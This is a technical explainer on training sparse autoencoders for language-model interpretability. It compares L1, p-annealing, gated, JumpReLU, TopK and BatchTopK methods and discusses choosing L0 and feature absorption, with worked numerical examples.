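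λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ‖)

If the L1 penalty multiplies each value by the length of its direction, a value of 0.01 on a direction of length 100 incurs the same penalty as a value of 1 on a direction of length 1. The lengths can change freely during training because rescaling them no longer lowers the penalty. The penalty still shrinks feature values because it grows with each feature's contribution to the reconstruction.

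Another common problem is dead features, which are inactive on every input or nearly every input. Early in training, most features' directions are still close to random and contribute little to the reconstruction, so lowering the features' values often reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. Once a feature's value is zero on every input, the ReLU passes back no gradient, and the feature can't recover unless other changes happen to reactivate it. In Wright and Sharkey's six autoencoders, between 6 and 422 of the 2,048 features never became active. Researchers often reinitialise dead features at intervals during training, which is called resampling. *Jumping Ahead* reports that weighting the penalty by the length of the directions made resampling unnecessary for one type of autoencoder.

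λ is also hard to choose because raising it to get fewer active features also shrinks their values more. The effect of a given λ also depends on the activations. With λ set to 0.002, Wright and Sharkey's autoencoders averaged 13 active features in the first layer and 81 in the last. If all activations were twice as large, λ would have to double to have the same relative effect, because the squared error would grow fourfold while the penalty would only double. Researchers therefore often rescale activations to a standard average size before training. Values of λ from two papers also can't be compared directly if only one paper divides the squared error by the number of dimensions.

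### Lowering the exponent during training

An L0 penalty avoids shrinkage but provides no useful gradient, because the number of active features changes in jumps. A compromise is to penalise fᵖ, the feature value raised to a power p between 0 and 1. With p = 1 this is the L1 penalty, and as p approaches 0 it approaches a count of the active features. At p = 0.2, the penalty on a value of 4 is only 1.3 times the penalty on a value of 1, compared with 4 times under L1. The penalty therefore shrinks large values only slightly, but it still rises steeply close to zero.

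Training with a low p, however, easily gets stuck in poor solutions. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, avoid this with a method they call p-annealing. They hold p at 1 for a number of steps, then lower it steadily to 0.2 by the end of training.

Lowering p during training also requires adjusting λ. A value of 0.1 contributes 0.1 to the penalty at p = 1 but 0.63 at p = 0.2, so a λ that suits the end of training is much too weak at the start. Each time p changes, the method rescales λ to keep the total penalty on recent data about the same.

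Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on two small language models because they could list the models' concepts in advance. One model was trained on the moves of 16 million human chess games and the other on the moves of 20 million randomly generated Othello games. The models receive only the moves, but earlier work had shown that their activations contain the state of the board. For chess, the researchers defined 768 concepts of the form "there is a white knight on f3", one for each color and type of piece on each square, as well as strategic concepts such as a pinned piece.

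The coverage score measures whether each concept has a matching feature. A feature counts as active when its value exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. Its F1 score for a concept is high only if it is active on most positions with the concept and on few others. Coverage is the average, over all concepts, of the best F1 score any feature achieves. A second score, board reconstruction, measures how well the features together recover the whole board. It uses only features that were right about some concept at least 95% of the time in 1,000 games, and is computed on another 1,000.

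Autoencoders with p-annealing had less shrinkage and consistently better coverage than those with a constant L1 penalty. The best coverage by any autoencoder was still only 0.48 for chess pieces and 0.52 for Othello discs, while linear probes, which are classifiers trained with the correct labels, scored 0.98 and 0.99. Board reconstruction was much better, at 0.85 and 0.95, so the features contained most of the information about the board even where no single feature matched a square. Autoencoders trained on a network with random weights scored far lower on both measures, so the features must depend on what the network had learned.

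These scores are based on whether a concept is present or absent, so they provide little evidence about whether p-annealing makes the values accurately reflect how strongly a concept is present. The scores also depend on which concepts are chosen. A feature for a common arrangement of several pieces might be useful for understanding the network but would get a low coverage score for each square.

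### Gated autoencoders

With an L1 penalty, the encoder uses one number to indicate both whether a feature is active and how large its value is. The penalty is necessary for the first purpose and distorts the second. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, compute the two separately. For each feature, their encoder calculates a gate score πᵢ and a magnitude score mᵢ, and combines them:

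fᵢ = ReLU(mᵢ) if πᵢ > 0, and fᵢ = 0 otherwise

Both scores come from the same direction in the activation and differ only in a learned scale and offset, so the gate adds just two parameters per feature.

Training the gate is harder than running it. The switch between off and on is a step, and a step has zero gradient everywhere except at the jump. The reconstruction error therefore gives no indication of where the gate should open. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solve this with a loss in three parts:

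‖x − x̂‖² + λ(ReLU(π₁) + … + ReLU(πₘ)) + ‖x − x̂′‖²

The first part is the ordinary reconstruction loss, with no sparsity penalty. The second applies the L1 penalty to the positive gate scores. This penalty alone would close every gate, so the third part trains the gate scores to reconstruct the activation too, giving x̂′. This second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the penalised scores don't affect the directions.

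In the example with three directions, the gate score for d₃ would settle near 0.9, just as the feature value does under L1. But the autoencoder uses only the sign of the gate score, so the magnitude score can still reach 1.0.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage by finding the number γ that minimises the squared error when all reconstructions are divided by it. γ is 1 for an unbiased autoencoder and below 1 if the reconstructions are too small. Gated autoencoders had a γ of about 1. Autoencoders trained with an ordinary L1 penalty had a lower γ, which fell further as λ increased.

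The main comparison covered the neuron activations of a one-layer language model and, in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, activations from three places in each of several layers. Because the extra reconstruction increases the compute per training step by up to 50%, the researchers gave the L1 autoencoders 50% more features. At any given L0, the gated autoencoders' reconstructions still preserved more of the language model's performance. At many sites, they needed only half as many active features to preserve the same performance. Some of this advantage might come from very small feature values, which raise an L1 autoencoder's L0 but contribute little and could be removed after training with little loss.

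Correcting shrinkage explains only a small part of the improvement. In one experiment, the researchers froze the directions of a trained L1 autoencoder and learned a new scale and offset for each feature's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage, but the reconstructions were still clearly worse than a gated autoencoder's. The rest of the improvement must come from better encoder and decoder directions. Rescaling the values afterwards therefore can't undo all the effects of an L1 penalty, because the penalty also affects which concepts the autoencoder finds.

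Better reconstruction did not clearly make the features easier to understand. Human raters, who did not know which type of autoencoder each feature came from, rated 342 features as interpretable, maybe interpretable or uninterpretable. On a scale from 0 to 2, gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude only that gated features are at least comparably interpretable.

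Anthropic researchers also reported, in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, that replacing the L1 penalty with either gating or TopK helped significantly, and that the two performed about equally well. In the chess and Othello experiments, Karvonen and colleagues found that p-annealing gave about the same coverage as gating and took less compute, although gating sometimes preserved more of the model's performance. Since p-annealing changes only the penalty, it can also be applied to the gate scores.

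### JumpReLU and an L0 penalty

Because the two scores in a gated autoencoder share a direction, the gate is equivalent to a threshold on the magnitude score. A simpler encoder can use such a threshold directly. The activation function JumpReLU does this:

JumpReLU(u) = u if u > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here u is the encoder's score for a feature, and θ (theta) is a positive threshold that the autoencoder learns separately for each feature. Suppose a feature's score is about 1.0 when its concept is present and anywhere up to 0.3 when it is absent. An ordinary ReLU would often activate by mistake. Lowering its offset by 0.3 prevents these mistakes but also reduces the correct value to about 0.7. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 prevents them and leaves the correct value at about 1.0.

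*Jumping Ahead* combines this function with a direct penalty on the number of active features:

‖x − x̂‖² + λL0

For a single feature, this produces the last column of the earlier table, where each value is either zero or unchanged. The penalty doesn't depend on the size of the values, so it doesn't shrink them, and lengthening the directions doesn't reduce the penalty.

The threshold θ is hard to train. A tiny change in θ usually has no effect on the loss for a given input, because no score lies exactly at the threshold, so the gradient is zero. But the loss averaged over all inputs does change smoothly with θ, since raising the threshold always sets a few more features to zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this average effect from the inputs whose scores fall close to the threshold.

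A straight-through estimator, a substitute gradient that allows training to pass through a step function, adjusts the threshold θ. It uses only scores within a narrow window of width ε around θ. If removing a feature with such a score would raise the squared error by less than the penalty λ on average, training raises the threshold. If the average rise would be greater than λ, training lowers it.

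With one feature and λ = 0.2, the threshold settles at √0.2, or about 0.45, where dropping a value adds exactly 0.2 to the squared error. A threshold of 0.3 is too low because dropping a value of 0.3 adds only 0.09, and a threshold of 0.6 is too high because dropping a value of 0.6 adds 0.36.

A window that is too narrow contains few scores and gives a noisy estimate, while one that is too wide includes scores far from the threshold and biases the estimate. The researchers found that a width of 0.001 worked well after they had rescaled the activations to a standard size. Only the thresholds are trained for sparsity, because all other parameters receive gradients only from the reconstruction loss.

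"Jumping Ahead: Improving Reconstruction Fidelity with JumpReLU Sparse Autoencoders" compared JumpReLU with gated and TopK autoencoders on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 features each and 8 billion training tokens. At the same L0, replacing activations with JumpReLU reconstructions harmed the language model's predictions less than replacing them with gated ones. JumpReLU's results were similar to TopK's and often slightly better. JumpReLU also needs neither the second reconstruction of a gated autoencoder nor the partial sorting required by TopK.

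JumpReLU autoencoders produce more features that are active on over 10% of tokens than gated ones do. These features made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 features, but they tended to be harder to interpret. Five human raters made 405 judgements of randomly chosen features and gave similar scores to all three types of autoencoder. Average automated scores differed slightly between types, but scores varied much more between features of the same type. The researchers call JumpReLU a mild improvement, and they tested it thoroughly on only one model.

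The threshold makes a feature's value easier to interpret in one respect, because it removes weak values, which are often unreliable. But it also makes the value jump between 0 and θ. If θ is 0.45, a score of 0.44 becomes 0 while a score of 0.46 stays 0.46, so a tiny change in the activation can make a concept seem to appear suddenly. These jumps also cause problems for attribution methods that estimate a feature's influence by changing the activation in small steps.

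### What recent autoencoders use

These comparisons date from 2024, and few large projects have since returned to a plain L1 penalty. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) is Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders, trained on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and on some layers of the 27B model. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also uses JumpReLU, but with a different penalty.

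The new penalty sets a target T for the number of active features and increases with the square of the distance from it:

λ(2/T)(L0 − T)²

Targets in the collection range from 10 to 150. Setting a target saves researchers from trying many values of λ to reach a desired L0. However, when the target is 100, the formula as written penalises an input with 50 active features as much as one with 150. The original L0 penalty always favours fewer features, which is more appropriate if some inputs contain fewer concepts than others.

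McDougall and colleagues add another penalty for features that are active too often. An aggressive version eliminated features that were active on more than 10% of tokens, which addresses the main weakness reported in *Jumping Ahead*. They keep all directions at length 1 and raise λ gradually from zero over the first 50,000 steps. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the training also used a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption, where a specific feature takes over from a general one.

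Anthropic also moved to learned thresholds. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues described their training methods in January 2025. They store the logarithm of each threshold, which guarantees that the threshold is positive, and they mention that they had not tested every design decision separately. A later forum post, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, recommends the recipe to people who had given up on JumpReLU. According to the post, most practitioners use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, because it is much easier to train and performs about as well. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the documentation for a widely used training library, also describes JumpReLU as harder to train than BatchTopK, though possibly better.

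Gating has become less common, but *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends it to features that can have negative as well as positive values. There is also still a case for L1, since Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with this penalty agreed more from one training run to the next than those with TopK. That consistency may justify some loss of accuracy in the values if the goal is mainly a reproducible list of concepts, but JumpReLU and TopK are better when the values are needed to measure how strongly each concept is present. McDougall and colleagues write that they are now less excited about research into new autoencoder architectures than about using existing ones to study strange behaviour in language models.

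## Fixing how many features are active

With a sparsity penalty, a researcher chooses the weight λ and usually learns how many features are active only after training. With TopK, the researcher instead chooses a number k, and the encoder keeps the k highest-scoring features on each input. No penalty is needed, but k is in effect a guess about how many concepts an activation contains, and a wrong guess can damage the directions as well as the feature values.

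### How TopK selects features

Makhzani and Frey (2013) developed the method in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, using images of handwritten digits and toys. The encoder computes a score for every feature, keeps the k largest scores as feature values and sets the rest to zero. The training loss is the reconstruction loss alone, and its gradient reaches only the k features kept.

Nothing in this loss depends on the size of the values, so TopK avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* by searching for better values, as in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. Their search closed only part of the reconstruction gap between L1 and TopK autoencoders, so TopK must improve more than the sizes of the values.

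The selection can still go wrong when directions overlap. Makhzani and Frey used the same matrix to encode and decode, so each score is the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. For the activation (0.6, 0.8), the scores of d₁, d₂ and d₃ are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. With k = 1, the encoder keeps d₃ and the reconstruction is perfect. With k = 2, it also keeps d₂, and the result is

1.0 d₃ + 0.8 d₂ = (0.6, 1.6)

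instead of (0.6, 0.8), a squared error of 0.64. The larger budget makes the reconstruction worse because d₂ and d₃ overlap, and the encoder counts the part they share twice.

Makhzani and Frey derived TopK from a slower algorithm that avoids this mistake. After choosing the features, the slower algorithm solves for the values that best fit the activation, which here would be 1.0 for d₃ and 0 for d₂. TopK skips the solving step and relies on training to find weights that make it unnecessary.

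Giving the encoder its own weights helps only partly. Since d₃ = 0.6 d₁ + 0.8 d₂, any encoder row with a positive score on d₃ must also have a positive score on d₁ or d₂. An autoencoder with k = 2 and no offsets therefore activates an unnecessary feature on at least one of the three directions.

Makhzani and Frey also proved when the highest scores belong to the right features. Let μ be the largest overlap (absolute dot product) between any two directions of length 1. The selection is correct if

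kμ ≤ smallest true value / (2 × largest true value)

If the activation is 0.6 d₁ + 0.8 d₂, the left side is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the right side is only 0.375, so the condition fails, and the encoder does choose wrongly. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is also hard to meet, since with 32 active features of equal strength, no two directions in the dictionary could overlap by more than 1/64.

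The number of active features, k, also affects what each feature represents. On handwritten digits, Makhzani and Frey found that features captured small local details at k = 100 and longer pen strokes at k = 40. With fewer features active, each one has to represent more of the image.

### Gains over L1 and the revival of dead features

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, brought TopK to large language models. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. In comparisons between autoencoders with 32,768 features, TopK reconstructed activations better than an L1 penalty at the same L0 and about as well as gating. Its advantage over L1 grew with dictionary size. TopK also preserved more of the language model's performance than its squared error alone would suggest.

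TopK features were also somewhat easier to describe. Gao and colleagues used an automatic method that explains a feature as a set of short token patterns, such as a particular word followed by any token. The patterns caught over 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK features as for L1 features, with only slightly more false matches. This suggests that TopK removes many small, spurious values, although the explanation method can describe only very simple features.

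These gains require a remedy for dead features, since a feature that never ranks among the top k receives no gradient. Without any remedy, up to 90% of the features in Gao and colleagues' autoencoders died. Their main remedy is an auxiliary loss, which gives dead features a separate task:

1. Mark as dead every feature that has been inactive for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the error e = x − x̂ that the active features leave.
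3. Take the dead features with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and use them alone to reconstruct e, giving ê.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the training loss, multiplied by a small number such as 1/32.

The dead features then learn directions that the active ones are missing, and can later enter the top k. This adds about 10% to the compute used in training. Gao and colleagues also started each encoder row parallel to its feature's direction, which further reduced the number of dead features. In their autoencoder with 16 million features, 7% were dead. In Templeton and colleagues' largest L1 autoencoder, only about 12 million of the 34 million features were alive, but it was trained on a different language model.

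Makhzani and Frey had used a simpler remedy, starting with k = 100 and lowering it steadily to 15 over the first half of training so that every feature had a chance to learn. If k is small from the start, a few features are selected for most inputs early on and keep improving, while the others never change.

### Sharing a budget across a batch

TopK keeps the same number of features for a comma as for a word full of meaning. Gao and colleagues call this a limitation and say it would be better to constrain the average L0. One of their most frequent features, which becomes more active later in a text, was active on about 40% of tokens. They think it would have been active on more tokens if TopK had not cut off its lower values.

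Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the budget to a whole batch of activations. For a batch of n activations, the encoder keeps the n × k largest scores, wherever they occur. Suppose k = 2 and two activations have these scores:

| Activation | Scores | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 5.0, 1.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 | 4.0, 3.5 | 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 |

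Both methods keep four values, but BatchTopK drops a weak feature of A and keeps a stronger one of B. Because BatchTopK compares scores across inputs, an input with a longer activation vector than the others will get more active features unless the researcher rescales the activations first.

A feature's value now depends on which other activations are in the batch. In a different batch, A might keep its score of 1.0. That is acceptable during training but not when someone wants to know which features are active on a particular sentence. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the selection with a fixed threshold θ, which is the smallest value kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. In the batch above, that value is 3.0. If it were 2.0 in a second batch, the threshold would be 2.5, and A, processed by itself, would keep only its score of 5.0. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*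 (2026) also selects by batch during training and by threshold afterwards.

The threshold turns the trained autoencoder into a JumpReLU autoencoder with one threshold for all features. The average L0 on new text can then differ from k, so it has to be measured again. A zero is also easier to interpret, because it no longer depends on the scores of other features.

Bussmann and colleagues trained TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders on a billion tokens of activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, with k set to 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK gave better reconstructions than TopK on both models and harmed the models' predictions less. With BatchTopK, the number of active features ranged from one to more than 80 per token. Many of the lowest counts came from the marker that opens each text, which carries little information.

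The comparison with JumpReLU was less clear. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK did better on both measures at every L0. On Gemma 2 2B, it always had the lower squared error, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at k = 16. BatchTopK's practical advantage is that a researcher can set the average L0 directly. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test whether people could interpret the features.

### How a wrong budget mixes concepts

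Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, roughly the average number of concepts present in an activation, and that an autoencoder with a different L0 learns the wrong directions. Other papers on sparse autoencoders often plot reconstruction error against L0 and treat any point on the curve as a legitimate choice.

The proof begins with two concepts in perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, and an autoencoder that can activate only one feature per input. The first concept appears alone in 40% of inputs, both appear together in another 40%, and neither appears in the rest. If the dictionary has one correct direction per concept, the autoencoder misses one concept whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.4. Tilting the first direction towards the second, in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4, lowers the error to 0.15.

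An even less faithful dictionary, with one direction for the first concept and another for the two together, would reduce the error in this example to zero. As with the "red square" feature, a tight limit on active features favors features for combinations, which then hide the concepts they combine.

A more general version of the proof covers any number of concepts in perpendicular directions. If some inputs contain more than k concepts, slightly tilting one of the correct directions lowers the error. Training will therefore move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

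Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked this on artificial activations with five concepts, with an average of two present at a time. One concept was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 found all five directions. With an L0 of 1.8, an autoencoder that started from the correct directions drifted away from them, and the features for the other four concepts each gained a positive component of the concept they were correlated with. These components were negative when the correlations were negative, and the features did not mix when the concepts were uncorrelated.

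The proof doesn't quite predict this pattern. It covers an autoencoder without offsets, where mixing a positive share of a second concept into the first concept's feature lowers the error if the two sometimes occur together, whatever their correlation. The trained autoencoders had an offset vector b, which can supply each concept's average contribution. The features then only need to capture departures from that average, which probably explains why the mixing followed the correlations.

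In a larger test with 50 concepts, 11 were present on average. The autoencoder recovered all the directions with an L0 of 11. With an L0 of 18, it mixed some concepts but still learned many correct features. With an L0 of 5, every feature was wrong to some degree, yet the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for one with the 50 correct directions. On a plot of reconstruction against L0, the correct dictionary would therefore look worse than the wrong one.

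This weakens many comparisons between types of autoencoder, including those above. A lower error at the same L0 may come from better values, better directions or more mixing. The problem is worst at low L0, where researchers often make such comparisons.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the mixing as a form of feature hedging, a term from their earlier work with Dulka. There, the cause was a dictionary with too few features, which forces one feature to cover several correlated concepts. The two causes can combine. When they gave an autoencoder only 25 features for the 50 concepts, the best L0 fell to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common concepts were present on average. Some mixing remained even at that L0.

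### Looking for the right number

Nobody knows how many concepts a real activation contains, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. For d₁, d₂ and d₃, the similarities are 0, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.47. If many features contain part of the same concept, their directions become more alike and the average rises. On the artificial activations, the average was lowest when L0 matched the true number of concepts.

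They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at a range of L0 values. As a check, they tested on more than 100 tasks how well a classifier could detect labelled concepts from a few features. In both models, the average similarity rose steeply when L0 fell below about 200, and the classifiers were most accurate near the same point. Most of the public autoencoders they looked up had an L0 below 100.

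The measure is more useful for ruling out a low L0 than for finding the best L0. In one layer of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and recommend using the measure alongside other tests. The measure also assumes that different concepts have nearly perpendicular directions. If a network represents "cat" and "dog" in similar directions, a correct dictionary will also contain similar directions, so the dictionary with the lowest average similarity may not be the best one.

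Even a single layer may not have one correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some of the Gemma autoencoder's features seemed purer than at 200, and others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the L0 was too high for some features and too low for others, since BatchTopK has only one threshold. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each feature, and it lost much less accuracy on the labelled concepts at high L0. On the artificial data, Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe also settled near the correct L0 for a wide range of λ.

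A harder problem is that the number of concepts depends on what counts as a concept. The artificial data have a definite number because the researchers built them from a list of concepts. A red square contains two concepts if the list includes "red" and "square", and one if it includes only "red square". The results on language models show that an L0 well below 200 is bad for detecting a particular set of labelled concepts in a few layers of two small models, but they don't show that 200 is the true number.

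Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe a 2025 method by Lee and colleagues that chooses the number of active features separately for each input. It adds features until the length of the vector of feature values is close to the length of the activation. The activation (0.6, 0.8) has length 1.0 and d₃ already has the value 1.0, so the method would stop after one feature. Comparing the lengths makes sense if the active directions are perpendicular, the same assumption as before. In practice, the method seems to give a much higher L0 than most researchers consider practical.

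### Adding a penalty back to TopK

TopK does not penalize the features it drops. With k = 32, a feature that ranks 33rd on thousands of unrelated images adds nothing to the loss, although a slight change in the scores would make it active on them. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) tests two versions of a penalty applied to the scores before the selection to make features more selective.

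One version applies an L1 penalty only to the scores that TopK is about to discard. This barely changes the values that the encoder keeps, so it avoids shrinkage. When the penalty also covered the kept scores, reconstruction got worse much faster as λ increased.

The other version penalises the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). The square of this ratio is a rough count of the features that matter. This count is 4 for the scores (1, 1, 1, 1) and 1.6 for (3, 1, 0, 0). Doubling all the scores leaves the ratio unchanged, so the penalty favours concentrating the total in fewer features but doesn't favour a smaller total.

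Both penalties apply only to features that TopK selects at least once in the current batch. Otherwise they would push down the scores of rarely used features with no reconstruction gradient to push them back up. In one case, removing this restriction raised the number of dead features from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

Jacquier and colleagues trained autoencoders on three image models and two datasets, with k set to 32, 64 and 128. They scored each feature by the similarity of the images on which it was active, giving more weight to high values. Here are the average scores on the ImageNet dataset with k = 32:

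| Image model | TopK alone | With L1 on discarded scores | With the L1/L2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |

Reconstruction was about as good as before or slightly better. The penalty on discarded scores improved the similarity score in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and k. The ratio improved it in 16 and lowered it marginally in the other two. The gains were often small, except on the supervised model. The researchers also chose λ to maximise this score on separate validation images, which gives the penalised versions some advantage. A different measure, the share of a feature's images that belong to its most common class, also improved.

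The ratio penalty also helps if k is changed after training. An ordinary TopK autoencoder reconstructs best near the k it was trained with. Both penalties removed the rise in error at larger k, but only the ratio penalty reduced the error at smaller k, because it had concentrated most of the information in the top few features. However, the ratio penalty also tended to leave more features dead.

These experiments also seem to contradict the advice to raise L0. For CLIP on ImageNet without a penalty, the average similarity score fell from 0.498 at k = 32 to 0.424 at k = 128. Gao and colleagues likewise found that token patterns explained features less well as k increased. But their features got better at detecting 61 labelled concepts as k rose, up to a point.

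The tests that favour a small k mostly measure whether the inputs that activate a feature have something in common, while those that favour a larger k measure whether a known concept has its own feature. For example, a feature for red squares is active on a more uniform set of images than a feature for red, so it gets a higher similarity score and is easier to describe, but it is worse at detecting red. The second kind of test is more relevant to detecting concepts.

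### A procedure for choosing k

The evidence above supports the following procedure, though nobody has tested it as a whole:

1. Fix the layer, the training data and the number of features. The best k may change with any of them, and a smaller dictionary usually needs a smaller k.
2. Rescale the activations to a standard size and use BatchTopK, so that k sets only the average.
3. Train at values of k that roughly double, such as 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, with at least two random starts each. Stay well below the number of dimensions in the activation. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768, Gao and colleagues found many features that were active very often from k = 256, and especially at 512.
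4. Plot the measures in the table below against k. Use reconstruction error to see how much an autoencoder leaves out, but not to choose k, because it usually improves as k grows and can favour mixed features.
5. Find the point below which the similarity between directions rises steeply, and train again at a few values around it. Choose the value there that detects labelled concepts best. Without labels, choose a value slightly above the steep rise.
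6. For the final run, start with a larger k and lower it. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, lowering L0 from 20 to the correct 11 gave the right features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many of them wrong.

| Plot against k | Sign that k is too low | Sign that k is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between decoder directions | It rises steeply as k falls | It rises slowly as k grows, or stays flat |
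| Accuracy in detecting labelled concepts from a few features | It improves when k is raised | It improves when k is lowered |
| Share of features active on more than 10% of inputs | Little information | It grows quickly |
| Reconstruction gained by enlarging the dictionary | Little information | It nearly disappears |
| Dot products of ordinary activations with the directions | They spread widely around zero | They spread widely, or a second group of large values appears |

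If the measures disagree, a k that is somewhat too high is safer than one that is too low, because it leaves more features intact. This matters most for someone who reads every non-zero value as "present" and so wants few weak activations. Training with a small k would reduce the number of weak activations but could also mix the concepts. Training with an adequate k and then raising the threshold is better, because it makes the reconstruction less accurate but leaves the directions unchanged.

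## Structured sparsity for groups and hierarchies of concepts

The number k limits how many features may be active on an input, but not which ones. Similarly, L0 and L1 penalties are as large for "red" with "square" as for "red" with "green", although one spot can be red and part of a square but not both red and green. Some concepts tend to occur together, some exclude one another, and some contain others, as "animal" contains "dog". Structured sparsity accounts for these relations by constraining which features may be active together.

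Ignoring that some concepts contain others causes the most visible problems. For example, every dog is an animal, but the sparsest dictionary has an "animal" feature that does not activate on dogs.

### Why an "animal" feature falls silent on dogs

Let a and d be perpendicular directions of length 1. Every animal contributes a to the activation, and a dog also contributes d. Two dictionaries reconstruct all animals perfectly:

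| | Separate features | Merged "dog" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | a and d | a and (a + d)/√2 |
| Values on another animal | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Values on a dog | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| L0 on a dog | 2 | 1 |
| L1 on a dog | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries have zero error, and the merged one is sparser on every dog, so training favours it. In this failure, called absorption, the "dog" feature supplies the animal direction on dogs. It is hard to notice because the "animal" feature still has the right direction and still responds to cats, horses and birds. Only its encoder row has changed, from a to a − d, which gives a score of 1 on other animals and 0 on dogs.

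Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the problem and proved that training can reach it in small steps. They add a share δ of a to the dog direction and subtract the same share of d from the encoder row for animals. On a dog, the animal value is then 1 − δ and the dog value is 1, and the reconstruction is perfect for every δ between 0 and 1. The proof lets the dog direction grow longer, so L1 falls from 2 to 1 as δ goes from 0 to 1. If all directions keep length 1, L1 is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls as δ grows, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. L1 falls however rare dogs are, as long as the data contains some.

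L0 falls only when the "animal" feature's activation reaches zero. But replacing the L1 penalty with TopK doesn't solve the problem, because an autoencoder that turns off "animal" on dog inputs can use the freed slot for another feature.

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on artificial activations with four concepts in perpendicular directions. One concept was present in 25% of activations and the others in 5% each. When the concepts were independent, an L1 autoencoder recovered all four. When one of the rare concepts could occur only with the common one, the common concept's feature stopped activating on inputs that contained both. The autoencoder still recovered the other two concepts perfectly.

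Absorption can also be partial. In another run, the strength of the common concept varied slightly around 1.0. When both concepts had strength 1.0, the common concept's feature had a value of only 0.22, and when the common concept's strength fell to 0.75, its feature was inactive. The rare concept's feature can supply only a fixed amount of the shared direction, so the common concept's feature supplies the rest. Absorption can also occur when the rare concept sometimes appears without the common one. With the rare concept occurring alone 5% of the time, the common concept's feature had a value of 0.67 when both concepts were present and 1.00 when only the common concept was. A feature's value can therefore misrepresent its concept's strength even when the feature is active.

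### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real networks by studying the first letter of a word, a concept they chose because its labels are unambiguous. They trained a linear classifier for each letter on activations of Gemma 2 2B and compared the classifiers with the features in the Gemma Scope autoencoders. No autoencoder's features detected first letters as well as the classifiers did.

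One autoencoder has a feature for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It is active on most such words but not on "short", which has its own feature. The direction of the "short" feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the classifier's direction for S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But its value on "short" is about five times the main feature's usual value, so it contributes a similar amount along the classifier's direction. Setting the "short" feature to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. This effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the part of the feature's direction that lay along the classifier's, so the model was using the spelling information stored in the feature.

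The absorption rate extends this test to all letters:

1. Find the feature, or the few features, that together best detect a letter.
2. Collect the words that the classifier gets right but on which all these features are silent.
3. For each word, estimate how much each active feature contributes to the model's answer.
4. Count an absorption if the largest contributor clearly exceeds the next one and its direction has some similarity to the classifier's.
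5. Divide the count by the number of words the classifier got right.

Absorption was more frequent in autoencoders with more features or a lower L0. It occurred in every autoencoder the researchers tested, including L1 and TopK autoencoders on two other language models. Letter features tended to be seldom wrong when active but miss many words when L0 was low, and to miss few words but often be wrong when L0 was high.

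The rate probably understates the problem, because it misses partial absorption and absorption spread across several features. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a fractional score that also counts cases in which the main features are active but too weak, and extends the test from letters to families of concepts. However, spelling is an extreme case of containment, since the word "short" always begins with S. Few concepts determine a broader one so strictly, so absorption rates for letters may not apply to topics or tones of voice.

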